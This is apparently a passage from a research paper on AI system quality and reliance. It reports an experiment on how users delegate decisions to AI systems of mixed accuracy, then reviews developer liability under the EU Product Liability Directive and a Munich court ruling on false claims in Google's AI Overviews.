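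The pool contained three, six or nine poor systems. Participants didn't know the number but knew it stayed the same. Some saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy rating, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the poor ones. Another group, which faced nine poor systems, saw enough to identify the good one with certainty.

The table gives the expected accuracy of a system picked at random and of one picked from those rated highly. Earlier studies suggested that people would get about 55 percent right on their own. The share of decisions handed over covers participants with and without ratings together; the two groups did not differ significantly.

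| Poor systems out of ten | Accuracy, random pick | Accuracy, highly rated pick | Decisions handed to AI | Extra correct answers per ten rounds from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Participants used AI less when more of the systems were poor, but they cut back far too little. With nine poor systems, they still let AI make a third of their decisions, although even with the ratings they would have done better deciding alone. They underestimated the number of poor systems when there were many and overestimated it when there were few. Their estimates improved little over 30 rounds.

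Tripling the number of poor systems lowered demand by less than half, even though participants saw every error immediately. This is discouraging for a theory that relies on customers leaving, but the experiment doesn't test that theory directly. The pool changed after every round, so nobody could stay with a good supplier or abandon a bad one. Prices were fixed and the systems were simulated, so no seller could respond by checking more or less. The results apply best to an anonymous market in which users try one unfamiliar tool after another. They apply less well to a law firm that has used the same research tool for a year and can react to its mistakes.

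The ratings changed which systems people chose, but not how often they used one. This gives sellers a reason to earn a high rating, but a poor system that does well on the test gains as much as a good one. The group that could identify the good system avoided the poor ones, but it handed over only 58 percent of its decisions and earned almost a fifth less than it would have by always using the good system. Accurate developers benefit from better information about quality only to the extent that users act on it.

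### The law on developers' liability

When courts sanction lawyers for filing invented citations, they apply a form of operator liability. European Union law on physical harm is moving toward developer liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for damage caused by defects. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

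An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One false all-clear would not necessarily meet that test, and a court might have to decide whether misleading 3 percent of its users makes a system defective. The directive makes such claims easier to bring by letting courts order a developer to disclose evidence. Courts must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

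The developer's liability to the patient is not reduced when someone else contributed to the damage. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the physician failed to check, so the directive resembles the model's developer liability more than its conditional rule. The physician may still owe compensation under national law. If the injured person is also the user, however, her own fault can reduce the award. For example, she might receive less if she took a chatbot's invented dose without checking it.

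Developers can't use a contract to exclude this liability toward the injured person, so telling users to verify every answer would not remove it. But the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A client who loses a lawsuit because of invented cases, or an investor misled about a company's earnings, would need another legal basis for a claim. The directive therefore gives developers much less reason to improve accuracy in law and finance than in medicine.

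German courts have also begun to deal with damage to reputation. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop showing false claims about two publishing companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had linked the companies to subscription traps and other dubious practices. According to PPC Land's *google loses host privilege for ai overviews on three grounds in munich*, one of the court's reasons was that the summaries contained claims found in none of their sources.

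The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so the protection that search engines have for other people's content did not apply. ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses* reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Checking by users would have been a weak safeguard for the publishers anyway, because a reader who believes the false claim can buy elsewhere and has little reason to check it or to stop using Google. The decision is an interim injunction and awards no damages, and Google said it would appeal.
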